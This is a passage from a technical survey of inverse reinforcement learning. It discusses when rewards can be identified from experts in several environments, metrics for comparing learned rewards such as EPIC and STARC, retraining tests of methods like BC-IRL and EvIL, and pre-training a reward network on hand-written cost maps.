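| Left, button 1 | 0 | −0.9y |
| Left, button 2 | −0.9x | 0 |
| Right, button 1 | 0.1x | y |
| Right, button 2 | x | 0.1y |

A reward that fits both experts can change only if the two columns are equal up to a constant. The left-bay rows then require y = −x. With this substitution, the columns differ by −0.9x in the left bay and by 1.1x in the right bay, and these differences are equal only if x = 0. The matrix has rank 3, as the condition requires. Behaviour in the crossed workshop distinguishes the two motives, because an expert who wants to be in the right bay changes buttons there, while an expert who only likes certain buttons does not.

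The condition fails in the following example. A yard is either wet or dry, and a robot can park over the drain or beside it. Wherever the robot parks, the yard is wet the next day with probability 0.75 in one town and 0.25 in another. The expert cannot affect the weather, so its parking choices don't show whether it prefers a dry yard. In both towns, raising the value of a dry yard by x raises the reward of both parking choices in a dry yard by x relative to a wet one. The same reward change is therefore consistent with both experts' behaviour, and the rank is only 2.

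### Variables outside the expert's control

Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If part of the state changes independently of the expert's actions and the rest of the state, demonstrations from any number of experts cannot determine the reward up to a constant. Many practical problems contain such variables, such as wind, customer demand and stock prices.

The remaining ambiguity may be harmless, because a new policy can't control the variable either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a test for the weaker goal of transfer to one particular new environment. Every reward that fits the existing experts gives the optimal policy in the new environment if and only if an extra expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Equivalently, adding the new environment to the matrix must raise its rank by exactly |S|.

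Rolland and colleagues tried this in a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind pushes the agent one cell at each step. Demonstrations under different wind patterns never determined the reward. But experts beyond the fourth added no further information about it, and the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow.

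The environments don't have to differ much for exact identification. In a 100-cell grid without wind, two experts were enough when random moves made up 40% of the dynamics for one and 20% for the other. Two experts in the same grid with different discount factors were also enough. In general, changing only the discount factor works under the same condition on the dynamics that lets a single expert determine a state-only reward. Rolland and colleagues add that one expert could replace several if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts to it.

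### Fewer environments with known features

Restricting the reward family removes some of the ambiguity before anyone collects demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues show this with a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Each state combines the firm's capital with its productivity, which varies on its own. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant would require a rank of 799. Experts in two economies that differ in how much productivity varies give a rank of only 552, which leaves 247 dimensions undetermined besides the constant.

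They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features: sales, remaining capital and investment. With d features, the matrix gains d columns, and the required rank becomes 2|S| + d, or 803 here. The model meets this requirement, so the two experts determine all three weights exactly. The reward has no undetermined additive constant, because no combination of these features is constant.

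One environment may be enough if the reward has few features and no combination of them equals a shaping term in that environment. The firm's reward has 8,000 state–action entries, and shaping accounts for only 400 dimensions of them, so three features would usually meet this requirement. A state-only reward also needs just one environment if the dynamics meet Kang's condition for separating reward from potential. But both results depend on the restriction on the reward being true. If the firm also cares about something that the three features omit, the learner may still find a unique but incorrect set of weights.

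### A second environment that adds almost nothing

The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of each expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how the condition can mislead when the policies are estimated from demonstrations. Its example amounts to a small change in the second town, where parking over the drain in a wet yard now raises by β the probability that the yard stays wet. The rank is then 3 for any β above 0, however small.

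Suppose a dry yard is worth 1 per day, a wet one 0, and β = 0.01. In a wet yard, the expert parks over the drain 49.8% of the time, while an expert with the opposite preference would do so 50.2% of the time. It takes about 50,000 observed choices to reduce the standard error to half that gap. With fewer choices, a learner could easily return the true reward with its sign reversed, since both experts look almost optimal under the reversed reward. In a third environment, where the agent's actions have a large effect on the state, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 (counting the bonus for randomness). The discounted reward in this task cannot exceed 10.

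Errors in the estimated dynamics cause a similar problem, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. To avoid misjudging the rank, Rolland and colleagues suggest checking that the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix is above ε√(2|A|) × γ, where |A| is the number of actions and each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one. For four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025. This check does not protect against noise in the observed policies.

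*Towards the Transferability* replaces the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that leave the expert's policy unchanged form a subspace. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. The smallest is always 0, because every environment's subspace contains the constant reward changes. The second principal angle, θ₂, measures how far apart the subspaces are once those constant changes are set aside. It is about 84° for the two workshops and 0.37° for the two towns with β = 0.01.

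Suppose each expert is within δ of optimal under the learned reward. The paper proves that a policy trained on this reward then loses at most

δ / (C sin²(θ₂/2))

of true return under any dynamics, where C depends on the task. The angle alone makes this bound about 44,000 times larger for the towns than for the workshops.

With demonstrations from only one environment, the bound depends on the largest principal angle between that environment and the new one, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that part of the loss. A designer should therefore collect demonstrations in environments that are very different from each other, or in one similar to the environment where the robot will work.

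The bounds are too loose for estimating how many demonstrations are enough. Their constant grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and it also grows as the expert becomes more deterministic. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and the standard amount of randomness, two of its factors already multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. The angle still seems useful for comparing environments. In a grid test, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Stronger winds increased the angle between the two environments, made the learned reward more accurate, and improved its transfer to a south wind and to a calm grid with shifted controls.

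### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list. They assume a reward that is linear in known features, and measure information by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives introduced with linear rewards. The loss may be flat in some directions in one environment but curved in those directions in another.

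The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. In the active phase, it calculates how much each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. It requests the next demonstration where this gain is largest, updates the reward and repeats.

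After N demonstrations, the worst loss across the listed environments is at most proportional to d × d* / N, apart from logarithmic factors. d is the number of reward dimensions that the environments can determine together, and d* is an effective dimension that is larger when random dynamics make demonstrations noisier. The guarantee applies if the warm-up uses no more than half the demonstrations and the learner doesn't request too many at once. The number of environments affects the warm-up but not this rate. If the learner kept taking the environments in turn, the same analysis would guarantee only a bound with the number of environments in place of d. For 100 environments and 10 dimensions, that bound is ten times larger.

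An environment not on the list has an additional error from any reward direction that matters there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations from the listed environments can't reduce this error, so the choice of environments still matters.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner had a list of ten environments to choose from and 100 demonstrations in total. In one kind of list, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, and in the other the differences were uneven. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

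| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active selection helps most when the environments differ unevenly, because some are then much more informative than others. When Villin and colleagues made all ten environments equivalent, every method performed about equally well. The bottom two rows show that the reward learned by single-environment IRL transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's policy.

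The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a navigation task with 100 random mazes. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. The proof doesn't explain the fivefold reduction, because it relies on the warm-up and shows an advantage for active selection only when environments outnumber reward dimensions. The mazes had up to 245 reward dimensions, because every state–action pair had its own feature.

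The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave plenty of open space, a maximum entropy expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable cells have the same reward.

All of these environments were small and had known dynamics. The method must also solve a decision process for every environment on the list, which could require a lot of computation in larger tasks. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but have not tested this.

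### Expert data in one environment, ordinary data in another

Sometimes the expert can work in only one environment, but there are recordings of ordinary behaviour in the environment where the robot will be used. For example, a driver might give demonstrations on a test track while other cars record how traffic moves in the city. Hao and colleagues designed their coupled method for this case. It needs a normalised reward, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity by itself.

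The values that the learner calculates for the new environment then contain errors from both the reward estimated from the demonstrations and the estimated dynamics of the new environment. The error in the reward comes partly from estimating the old environment's dynamics and partly from the residual, the amount by which the fitted function fails to satisfy its own equation in the old environment. A neural network trained for a limited time will usually leave some residual.

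A two-stage method, which plans with the finished reward, passes this residual on. The coupled method fits the old and new environments in one optimisation:

1. It chooses a candidate value function for each environment.
2. It chooses two further functions that look for places where the candidates violate their equations, and penalises those violations.
3. It adjusts all four together, so a violation in the new environment also affects the fit in the old one.

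Near the solution, this feedback adds a correction that cancels, to first order, the reward error caused by the residual. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer.

The sepsis results reported earlier support this account. They come from the smallest set of expert episodes, where the coupled method's advantage was largest, and from the least random target policy. With two target policies that were more random, the coupled method reduced the squared error in the state values by 91% and 87%, and the loss from following the policy by 4% and 1%. The two-stage method's errors were concentrated on the actions its own policy chose.

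A less accurate reward can come with more accurate state values in the new environment. One variant started from the two-stage solution and learned a joint correction. With the least random target policy, its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage method, but its error in the state values was 6.4, compared with 83.4. Its reward error was high because it estimated the no-treatment action poorly, and the normalisation defines every other reward relative to that action.

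The coupled method solves a larger problem, so it may not always do better with limited data. Its guarantee also requires the expert's data to cover the situations that the best policy in the new environment would reach. Because the fit includes the new environment, the method must be refitted for each additional environment.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

The identification results assume that the expert follows the maximum entropy model with a known discount factor and temperature (degree of randomness), and that the expert understands each environment's dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no simple model can fully capture how human preferences produce behaviour, and notes that human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard models. It derives exact conditions on how far an expert may depart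 from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong.

One reply is to widen the model to allow other patterns of random choice. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if any strongly convex function replaces the entropy term, but they leave open whether the wider model describes people any better.

Another response is to bound the resulting error. Villin and colleagues do this for an expert who acts as if the reward were slightly different from the true one. When the learned reward is transferred, the error is the usual one plus a term proportional to the expert's own loss under the true reward, and more demonstrations do not remove that term. If only the assumed temperature is wrong, the bound on the expert's loss grows with the square of the relative error in the temperature, so a 50% error makes the bound 25 times as large as a 10% error does.

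This bound requires a single, slightly different reward to explain the expert in every environment. An expert with false beliefs about the dynamics may violate this requirement, and demonstrations from several environments can sometimes reveal those beliefs. In one environment, any policy that gives every action a positive probability has some reward that fits it. In two grids of 100 cells with four actions, the policies contain 600 independent probabilities, but a reward has only 399 free values apart from the constant. If the model is wrong, there will therefore often be no reward that fits both policies.

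But the check can fail if the expert in the crossed workshop doesn't notice the crossed wires and presses each button with the same probability as in the normal workshop. The two policies are then equal, and the rank condition allows only constant value functions, so the only reward that fits is log π(a | s), up to a constant. This rewards pressing the buttons themselves, and a maximum entropy robot trained on it presses them with the same probabilities in every environment.

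## How learned rewards are tested and where they fail

A learned reward can explain every demonstration and still be wrong. Researchers check for this by comparing it with the true reward, or by training a new policy on it and watching what the policy does. The two tests measure different things, so a reward can pass one and fail the other.

### Squared error and correlation

The most direct way to compare a learned reward with the true one is to take the average squared difference between them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains that this measure penalises harmless changes of scale and can miss a serious error. If all the true rewards are tiny, reversing their signs produces only a tiny error but turns the best policy into the worst.

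Correlation avoids both problems, because it ignores scale and added constants. Researchers compute it either for single steps or for the returns of whole episodes (runs of the task). Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, report a striking example. Their method trains only the function Q of the maximum entropy model. Q determines the soft value V and the policy, and the reward for a transition then follows as

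r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Adjusting the Q-function searches over rewards and policies together. When actions are discrete, there is no separate policy to solve for. With 10 demonstrations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, episode returns under the learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with those under the true reward.

This result is weaker than it looks. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode ends when the robot falls. Longer episodes therefore tend to have higher returns, so even a constant positive reward could give returns that correlate well with the true ones. GAIL reached a correlation of 0.90 in the same comparison, although its discriminator tends towards a constant output as training succeeds.

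The correlation is also measured in the training environment. In the earlier two-bay example, the learned reward was 0 for moving right and −1 for moving left, while the true reward was 1 in the right-hand bay. For one trip right and one trip left, with γ = 0.9, the learned returns are 0 and −1 and the true returns are 0.9 and 0, so their correlation is exactly 1. But after the mechanic crosses the wires, a robot that maximises the learned reward goes to the wrong bay. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so a user can't simply reuse them in another environment.

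Correlating the rewards for single steps has the opposite fault, because it penalises harmless shaping. On the same two trips, this correlation is only 0.33, even though the learned reward leads to the right decision under the original wiring.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this stricter correlation on six maze and robot-manipulation tasks. It averaged 0.53 for IQ-Learn, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.77 for the paper's own method. The drop from the 0.99 on Hopper reflects the different tasks as well as the change of measure.

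Their method starts with a diffusion policy, a network that produces expert-like actions by gradually removing noise. In the maximum entropy model, this network determines how Q changes with the action, but leaves an unknown constant in each state. The method chooses these constants, which are a shaping potential, by favouring small rewards and setting the value of end states to 0. Its high correlation therefore depends partly on how well these choices suit the true rewards of the six tasks.

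### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC, a distance that removes shaping before it computes a correlation. Let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action in state s and arriving in a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

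Adding a potential to the reward changes m by just enough to cancel the potential. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that a distance between rewards should be able to equal 0 for two equivalent functions even if their values differ.

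EPIC can detect differences between rewards that never affect behaviour in the training environment. For the two-bay reward, the EPIC distance is 0.63 if the coverage distribution weights every combination of state, action and next state equally. Some of these combinations are impossible under the original wiring, such as pressing "right" and arriving on the left, and the learned reward is wrong on those.

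The paper also proves that the EPIC distance sets an upper bound on the true return lost under any dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is too loose to predict the actual loss, because with γ = 0.9 it is at least 160 times the EPIC distance multiplied by the size of the true reward.

EPIC's weak point is the choice of coverage distribution, meaning the transitions used to compare rewards. The paper demonstrates this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and the expert almost never does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward is therefore only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on the expert's, although a policy trained on Mirage fails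 badly. Using transitions from a mixture of the two policies raises the distance to 0.397.

Very broad coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. These errors don't matter if the transitions can never happen.

STARC distances, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose, avoid this by using the dynamics of one environment. A common version has three steps:

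1. Convert each reward into advantages, which measure how much better each action is than a fixed policy's average, for example that of a random policy.
2. Divide the advantages by their overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The conversion removes shaping and averages over the next states, so rewards on impossible transitions have no effect. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that it gives upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss, as a share of the range of achievable returns. EPIC gives neither limit in this form because it depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when every policy has almost the same return.

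In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the true return lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC is less precise in large environments, where it is estimated from samples. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

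The table applies each test to the two-bay reward. The STARC figures use a scale from 0 to 2.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation of episode returns | 1 |
| Correlation of single steps | 0.33 |
| EPIC | 0.63 |
| STARC, original wiring | 0 |
| STARC, crossed wiring | 2 |
| Return lost by a new policy, original wiring | 0 |
| Return lost by a new policy, crossed wiring | 0.9, all that was available |

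A STARC distance of 0 therefore guarantees that two rewards rank policies the same way only in the environment whose dynamics were used to calculate it. Testing whether a learned reward transfers to a new environment requires that environment's dynamics, or at least a way to sample from them.

### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

The retraining test freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy under the true reward, usually by the expected value difference. Of the tests, it is closest to how someone would reuse a reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* explains that a wrong reward can pass if its errors don't matter in the test environment, and that a correct reward can fail if the reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't find the best policy. The exaggerated mud penalty passed in the yard for the first reason.

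The paper reports this test on the maze task from Fu and colleagues' AIRL experiments, which has a second version with the wall moved. It compares rewards learned from three kinds of synthetic data: demonstrations, preferences between pairs of trajectories, and numerical labels of the true reward. The returns are averages over nine runs, and higher is better. EPIC uses transitions from a random policy.

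| Reward | Learned from | EPIC | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | – | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | labels | 0.036 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference model | preferences | 0.069 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | demonstrations | 0.572 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state–action | demonstrations | 0.776 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

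Both AIRL rewards had produced good policies during AIRL training, but new policies trained on them failed even in the original maze. The paper suggests that the rewards were reasonable on the original policies' transitions, but not on those of a policy starting from scratch. The preference model did well, but it used both different data and a different objective, so the table doesn't show which of these helped.

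In the moved-wall column, the policy trained on the preference model outscored the one trained on the true reward. This should be impossible if both had reached their optimum, so the scores also depend on how well each policy was trained.

These results conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward after the wall moved. Differences in implementation may explain the conflict. Either way, a single successful transfer experiment is weak evidence that AIRL reliably recovers a reusable reward.

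### How BC-IRL differentiates through the policy update

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes many retraining failures to the maximum entropy objective. A flexible network can satisfy this objective by assigning high rewards to the demonstrated paths and low rewards everywhere else. The learned reward then gives little guidance to a new policy that starts far from those paths.

BC-IRL judges a reward by how it changes the policy. Each round has two parts:

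1. Run the current policy, score the states it visits with the learned reward, and improve the policy by one step of PPO.
2. Compare the improved policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, and adjust the reward to reduce the squared difference.

The second part needs to know how the reward affected the policy. If ψ stands for the weights of the reward and θ′ for the improved policy's weights, the chain rule gives

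derivative of the loss for ψ = (derivative of the loss for θ′) × (derivative of θ′ for ψ)

The last factor comes from differentiating through the policy update itself.

Suppose a robot on a line moves θ metres to the right on average, with some random variation, and the expert always moves 1 metre to the right. Let the reward be ψ times the robot's final position. Each extra metre earns ψ, so a policy update with step size 0.1 gives θ′ = θ + 0.1ψ. The imitation loss is (θ′ − 1)², and its derivative with respect to ψ is 2(θ′ − 1) × 0.1. If θ and ψ both start at 0, the derivative is −0.2, so gradient descent increases ψ. The reward is now higher further to the right, which pushes the policy towards the expert's action.

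In longer tasks, the policy update depends on rewards in all the states the policy explores, so the method trains the reward in those states too. This is the main difference from ordinary behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy actions and produces no reward. The method only works with policy updates that are differentiable with respect to the reward. This rules out SAC in its usual form, where the reward affects the policy only through a separately trained value estimate.

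Because the policy takes only one step per round from where it last stopped, the reward is trained to improve the current policy. The loss does not directly require a new policy trained fully on that reward to match the expert, so the retraining test is still necessary.

### BC-IRL's results on new starts and goals

The first task was to move a point to the centre of a plane in five steps. There were four demonstrations, and the new starting positions did not overlap with the old ones. Szot and colleagues trained each new policy for 5 million steps, as many as they had used to learn the reward. The table gives the squared final distance from the goal, averaged over three runs, so lower is better. f-IRL matches the states the learner visits to those the expert visits.

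| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Exact maximum entropy IRL | – | 0.30 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

Guided cost learning is the clearest case of learning a good policy but an unusable reward. Its original policy reached the goal exactly, but a new policy trained on the learned reward ended far from the goal, even when it began from the original starting points.

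AIRL's average probably combines successful and failed runs. The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but the standard error of three distances can't exceed their mean, as AIRL's 0.78 does. If 0.78 is the standard deviation between runs, two runs that ended at 0.08 and one at 1.43 would produce the reported figures.

Much of AIRL's failure was due to slow learning. With 15 million steps instead of 5 million, its new policies reached 0.08 ± 0.01, the same as from the old starts. AIRL's reward is high along the demonstrated paths, which form an X that crosses at the goal. A policy that explores for long enough finds the X and follows it to the centre. BC-IRL's reward is closer to a smooth bowl, which points towards the goal from everywhere. The remaining gap between 0.08 and 0.04 is partly due to an error in the reward itself, because AIRL's reward peaks 0.04 from the centre and BC-IRL's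 peaks 0.02 from it.

BC-IRL's advantage nearly vanished when the researchers added an obstacle and lengthened the task to 50 steps. From new starts, it scored 0.79 ± 0.65 (lower is better), compared with 0.83 ± 0.01 for exact maximum entropy IRL and 1.42 ± 0.18 for AIRL. Even from the old starts, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward averaged 0.62, while its original policy scored 0.08. A hand-written reward for moving closer to the goal produced better policies than BC-IRL's reward did.

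The next task was to move a simulated robot arm's hand to within 10 cm of a goal. The goals in the 100 demonstrations were inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests used larger cubes. The largest had 55 cm sides, so only about 5% of its volume was in the training region. The table gives success rates.

| Method | 0.25 m | 0.4 m | 0.55 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC-IRL, new policy trained on the reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
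| AIRL, new policy trained on the reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL, old policy reused | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL, old policy reused | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Behavioural cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the 0.4-metre cube, training a new policy on AIRL's reward worked much better than reusing the old policy, but in the largest cube it worked no better. The results were similar when the goals excluded the training region, with success rates of 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL. An appendix to the paper lists AIRL's success rate in the largest cube as 38% instead of 34%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

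More demonstrations from the old region did not help AIRL. In the largest cube, it succeeded 42% of the time with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100. BC-IRL's success rate rose only from 69% to 76%, well within the variation between runs.

In a third task, three robot fingers had to reach target positions after a single demonstration. With the widest range of new starting positions, the error was 0.0061 for BC-IRL and 0.0117 for AIRL. But BC-IRL was already more accurate from the original starting position, at 0.002 compared with 0.007, so this result is weaker evidence that it generalises better.

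### EvIL: a shaping term for faster retraining

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found the same retraining problem in larger simulated robots. They trained new policies on rewards from a standard adversarial method, in the same environment as the expert's demonstrations. The new policy's score was negative on the four-legged Ant, and training stalled well below the expert's level on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid.

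Their explanation begins with how often an algorithm retrains its policy. Early IRL methods solved the whole decision process after every change to the reward, so the final reward had already passed something like a retraining test. Modern methods save computation by improving the policy only slightly after each change, so they can end up, as AIRL did, with a final reward that no longer penalises early mistakes.

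Sapora and colleagues made three main changes, and called the result IRL++:

- The discriminator trains on trajectories from every earlier policy, not only from recent ones.
- Five discriminators train on data from five different policies, and the reward is their average.
- The algorithm occasionally restarts a policy from random weights, more often early in training than late.

New policies trained on IRL++ rewards came much closer to the expert's performance, but some needed a lot of training. A shaping potential can reduce this training, but the demonstrations don't determine it, so EvIL freezes the IRL++ reward and learns the potential separately.

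In theory, the optimal value function is an ideal potential when the dynamics are deterministic. The shaped reward is then the advantage of each action, and the agent can act optimally by looking one step ahead. But an estimate of that function is usually accurate only in states that good policies visit, while a new policy begins almost everywhere else. EvIL searches directly for a potential that speeds up training:

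1. Make 64 slightly different random versions of the potential.
2. Train a new policy with each version, and measure the area under its learning curve. The area is larger if the policy improves sooner.
3. Move the potential towards the versions with larger areas, and repeat for 300 generations.

EvIL uses an evolution strategy, which needs only scores, not their derivatives. It measures the learning curve using the learned reward because the true reward is unknown. EvIL can therefore help a policy find the optimum of the learned reward, but it can't correct a reward whose optimum is wrong.

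With 100 expert trajectories, new policies trained with EvIL matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the standard reward. Shaping with the expert's own value estimate worked well on Ant but slowed training on the other three robots, which supports the concern about unfamiliar states.

Sapora and colleagues then tested transfer on Hopper, Walker and Ant. In one test, the environment replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones. In another, they changed the lengths of the robots' limbs and the ranges of their joints, and averaged the results over ten variants. In both tests, EvIL outperformed behavioural cloning and IRL++ without shaping. Shaping improved the final scores as well as training speed. Since shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, the policies trained without it had probably not reached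 the optimum.

The search takes a lot of compute because it involves 19,200 training runs, though each run for Hopper and Walker covered only the first 20% of normal training. Sapora and colleagues recommend the search when a cheap simulator is available and practice on the real robot is costly.

### Rewards that rely on accidental correlates

A learned reward can also depend on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data. In the earlier yard, where mud and slopes always coincide, a network could learn to penalise slopes instead of mud. All the tests above would give this reward a perfect score if they used only cells from that yard, because it equals the true reward in every cell. Adding impossible moves between those cells, as EPIC can, would not reveal the error. A test must include a dry slope or a level patch of mud to distinguish the two rewards.

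The highway experiment by Levine and colleagues shows this kind of failure in rewards learned from demonstrations, since several methods' rewards worked only on the training highway. Objectworld's irrelevant colours are a milder test because the objects are placed at random, so no colour consistently accompanies the reward.

AIRL's X-shaped reward has a similar fault. In the demonstrations, being on one of the four paths coincided with making progress towards the goal, and the network learned to reward being on a path.

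Learning from preferences can have the same problem. If none of the compared trajectories contains a dry slope, a user's choices can't show whether mud or slope matters. A researcher can ask for comparisons that separate the two, but only after suspecting that the model confuses them.

### Separating four causes of failure

A new policy can fail on a learned reward for several reasons, each needing a different remedy, and the final score alone doesn't show which one applies. The reward function may have too little capacity to represent the true reward. The training data may have missed important states, or the objective may have favoured the wrong reward among those that fit the data. The reward may also have the right optimum but be so poorly shaped that training can't reach it.

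A useful first check is to use the learned reward to score both the new policy and a reference, which can be the expert or a policy trained on the true reward. If the new policy scores lower, it has failed to find behaviour that the learned reward already favours, which points to poor shaping or a weak training algorithm. If it scores higher but earns less true reward, the learned reward is wrong and more training is unlikely to help.

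The tests below change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited capacity | Fit the same reward function directly to the true reward over many states | A large error remains |
| Missing coverage | Add data from the states where the reward fails | The failure disappears |
| Training objective | Change the objective but keep the data, reward function and policy optimiser | The failure disappears |
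| Poor shaping | Train the new policy for much longer, or compute the optimal policy exactly | The policy recovers without any change to the reward |

The longer training run showed that AIRL failed in point navigation mainly because its reward was poorly shaped. Szot and colleagues did not report the same check for the reaching task, so AIRL's 34% there could be due to slow learning, a wrong reward or both. Poor shaping can't fully explain AIRL's results in the maze with the moved wall, because shaping doesn't affect EPIC distance, and the AIRL rewards were still 0.572 and 0.776 away from the true one.

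Poor coverage is a likely cause of the failures that IRL++ fixed, because the method's main changes all expose the reward to a wider range of the learner's behaviour. But IRL++ also changed the regularisation, so it's unclear how much of the overall improvement came from wider coverage.

The evidence about the objective comes mainly from comparing BC-IRL with maximum entropy methods that used the same demonstrations and, in most cases, the same policy optimiser. BC-IRL's rewards generally transferred better, but the two nearly tied in the obstacle task, which suggests that the advantage depends on the task. Chen and colleagues' newer comparison includes neither BC-IRL nor EvIL, and they trained new policies only in the original environments.

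None of these retraining experiments isolates the effect of network capacity. The regression model in the maze comes closest. This network, trained on reward labels, did almost as well as the true reward, so AIRL probably did not fail there for lack of capacity, unless its reward networks were much smaller. A larger network could even do worse when the demonstrations cover the state space poorly, because it has more ways to fit the demonstrated states while giving arbitrary rewards elsewhere.

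## Pre-training on a hand-written cost function

A reward network can output arbitrary rewards for places that the demonstrations do not cover. One remedy is to train it on sensible values for those places before training it on demonstrations. Robotics engineers often already have such values, because they write cost functions (negative rewards) by hand for their route planners. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, trained a network to reproduce a hand-written cost function and then refined it with maximum entropy deep IRL.

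### Cells with no training signal

Most cells in a typical map contribute almost nothing to training, because the gradient depends on the difference in visits and neither the expert nor the planner enters them. Each map in this experiment covered 25 × 25 metres in 25-centimetre squares, or 10,000 cells, and a 13-metre drive crosses only about 50 of them. The planner's routes add more cells, but they tend to stay near the drive because they have the same start and end.

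Wulfmeier and colleagues contrast this with image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and receives an error for each. An IRL network must estimate the reward of unvisited cells from their resemblance to visited ones. That resemblance was unreliable here because the vehicle used LIDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The beams spread out, so a distant wall returns fewer points than a near one and gives the network different input. The resulting cost maps were noisy and contained false obstacles.

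A hand-written cost function assigns a value to every cell. The one in this experiment marks a cell as an obstacle if the height difference between its highest and lowest laser points exceeds a threshold, then widens each obstacle to allow for the size of the vehicle. A computer can apply this rule to any laser scan, so nobody has to label the maps.

### Regression first, then demonstrations

Training has two stages:

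1. The network predicts the hand-written cost of every cell from the laser scan. The error is the difference between the two costs, so every cell contributes to the gradient.
2. Maximum entropy deep IRL starts from those weights and adjusts them to fit the demonstrations.

The second stage can undo the first if it changes the weights too much. The researchers used lower learning rates and early stopping to guard against both this and overfitting, according to Wulfmeier's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (2018), which describes the experiment in more detail. They decided when to stop by checking the network's performance on a held-out 5% of the training data. A pre-trained network needs fewer iterations to converge.

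Early stopping only partly protects the hand-written costs, because the held-out data also consists of drives. It can be used to measure how well the network predicts routes, but gives little indication of whether distant cells have kept sensible values.

### Results on 25,000 drives

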